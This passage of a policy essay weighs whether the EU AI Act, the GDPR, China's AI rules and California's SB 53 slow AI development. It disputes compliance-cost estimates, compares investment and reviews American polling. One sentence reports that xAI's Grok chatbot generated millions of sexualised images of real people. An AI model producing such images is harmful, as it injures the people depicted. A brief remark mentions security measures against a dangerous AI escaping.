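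Frey and Presidente cite other studies that give critics of the GDPR better evidence. Those studies found less venture investment in technology firms and fewer new apps on Google Play.

The AI Act figures come from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published in 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act. It forecast the effects of a draft, three years before the act became law. It estimated that a small or medium-sized business would pay at most €400,000 for a high-risk system, and Brookings presented that maximum as a cost per company.

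Mueller relied on a study that the think tank CEPS and two partners wrote for the European Commission, and CEPS objected to how he used it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that setting up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for checking a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest setup cost plus one year of maintenance comes to about €400,000. Only a firm that makes high-risk AI and has no such system would pay the full amount.

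CEPS had also estimated that compliance could add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system if the firm met none of the requirements already. CEPS thinks Mueller applied that 17 percent to all AI spending. It assumed that about 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, so if those systems cost about as much as others, the average increase across all systems would be at most 1.7 percent. Mueller thought the high-risk category would be far wider, covering more than a third of the economy, but even then the same calculation gives an average increase of only about 6 percent.

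Mueller and Commission staff disagreed partly over whether to count quality management. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defends including it, while Commission staff reply that most companies making AI already have it. That is probably true of medical-device makers but less likely to be true of new software firms.

Mueller expected the act to cost businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE later estimated €3.3 billion a year, compared with €60.2 billion for cybersecurity rules, in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

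### Was Europe behind anyway?

The gap in private AI investment between the United States and Europe predates the AI Act, which became law in August 2024. In 2023, by Brookings' own figures, the United States attracted €62.5 billion, while the EU and Britain together attracted €9 billion. Google, Amazon and Facebook had become giants before the GDPR existed. European firms have other handicaps, including expensive energy, slow planning decisions and salaries that Brookings puts at half the American level or less.

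Britain is a useful comparison because it left the EU before the AI Act and never adopted it. It kept a privacy law based on the GDPR, so we can't learn much about the GDPR's effects from it. But Britain's only frontier developer, DeepMind, is American-owned, which suggests that avoiding the AI Act is not enough for a country to have a frontier developer of its own.

European regulation may still have done harm. Investors knew from April 2021 that an AI law was coming and may have stayed away in advance. Older European rules, on employment or planning for example, may have done more harm than either of the famous laws.

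The EU has accepted that part of the AI Act could not work on schedule. The duties for high-risk AI were due in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and implementing a single standard can take 6 to 12 months, according to *Making digital regulation work*. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* adds that only eight member states had clearly named the authorities that firms were supposed to consult. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

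The act's most expensive duties have not yet applied to anyone, so paying for them can't be why Europe is behind. But firms had spent years preparing for rules whose details nobody could give them. That uncertainty is also a burden, especially for firms without a legal department.

### China has rules as well

China regulates its AI developers. A 2022 rule requires companies to submit security assessments of the algorithms that recommend content. Since August 2023, many companies have also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The rules hold them responsible for their models' output, including political content that the Communist Party forbids. According to the Stimson Center, China was until recently a textbook case of fragmented AI regulation, with separate rules for separate uses.

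China's lag behind the US has roughly halved since May 2024, although its 2023 rules were in force throughout. A country can evidently require approval before a model is released and still follow the leader closely.

But China might have been closer to the US without its rules. The government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 cut their market value by about $1 trillion, and probably helps explain why private investors put so little into Chinese AI. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer can keep training while it waits for approval. American lawmakers who wanted a licensing system could copy that exemption.

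### Can rules help?

Some people think safety rules would strengthen the American position by making foreign customers trust American products. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in CyberScoop's *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy could cost it the global* that American rules are too weak for the country's AI products to be widely adopted in places like Europe. The article cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which generated millions of sexualised images of real people. Several countries threatened to ban or restrict it.

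Navigating AI Risks cites credit cards as a case where regulation helped an industry. In the early 1970s, card companies made customers pay for fraud even when a thief had stolen the card. In 1974, Congress limited how much customers could owe for fraud, and people began to trust the cards more. The companies, which now had to bear the losses, built some of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud.

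A liability rule has helped an industry before, but that doesn't show that one would increase AI exports. American chatbots are already popular around the world under light regulation. Open Chinese models have spread widely even though they did worse in CAISI's safety tests. Trust probably matters more to a hospital or a ministry than to someone who wants help with a letter.

Safety rules could help more directly by improving security. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Alexander points out that measures to stop a dangerous AI from escaping would also make it harder for Chinese spies to break in. The theft of a frontier model could shorten America's lead by months, so a rule that prevented one theft might save more time than many years of two-day delays would lose. But requiring companies to explain their security would help only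 if it led them to improve it.

Rules might also prevent an accident that provoked much harsher ones, as thalidomide did in American drug approval.

### What Americans say they want

Most Americans favour AI safety over speed. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 US adults conducted from 24 to 27 September 2026, found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A Korean news report on the poll, 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, adds that 81 percent put safety ahead of innovation, though 69 percent also thought it important to compete with China.

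In an October AP-NORC poll, adults rated the importance of each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

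Answers in other surveys depended heavily on the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Respondents to a Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

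These answers are less contradictory if people think America could keep its lead under moderate rules. Based on the arithmetic, they are probably right about testing and reporting requirements, but they would have to choose between a long compulsory wait and keeping the lead.

### Evidence that would settle it

SB 53 is the first real test. China's lag was about the same at the end of 2026 as before the law took effect, so any harm to the US lead was too small to detect. But one year is a short period, and estimates of the lag are too imprecise to reveal a delay of a few days. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing when each model finished training, when testing ended and when it went on sale. Regulators would also need to know how much of the testing the company would have done without the law.

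Europe's postponement of its high-risk duties could help show whether they deter investment. If they do, investment in hiring software and similar products should have risen after July 2026 relative to AI products that the duties never covered, and should fall again relative to them as December 2027 approaches. Comparing firms within the same country would keep Europe's energy prices and salaries from skewing the comparison, because they affect both groups.

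The claim that safety rules help American exports needs evidence from buyers. Foreign hospitals and ministries that turned down an American model could say whether their reason was safety, price or fear that the US government would cut off their access. If few mentioned safety, the case for American rules would have to rest on the accidents they prevent.
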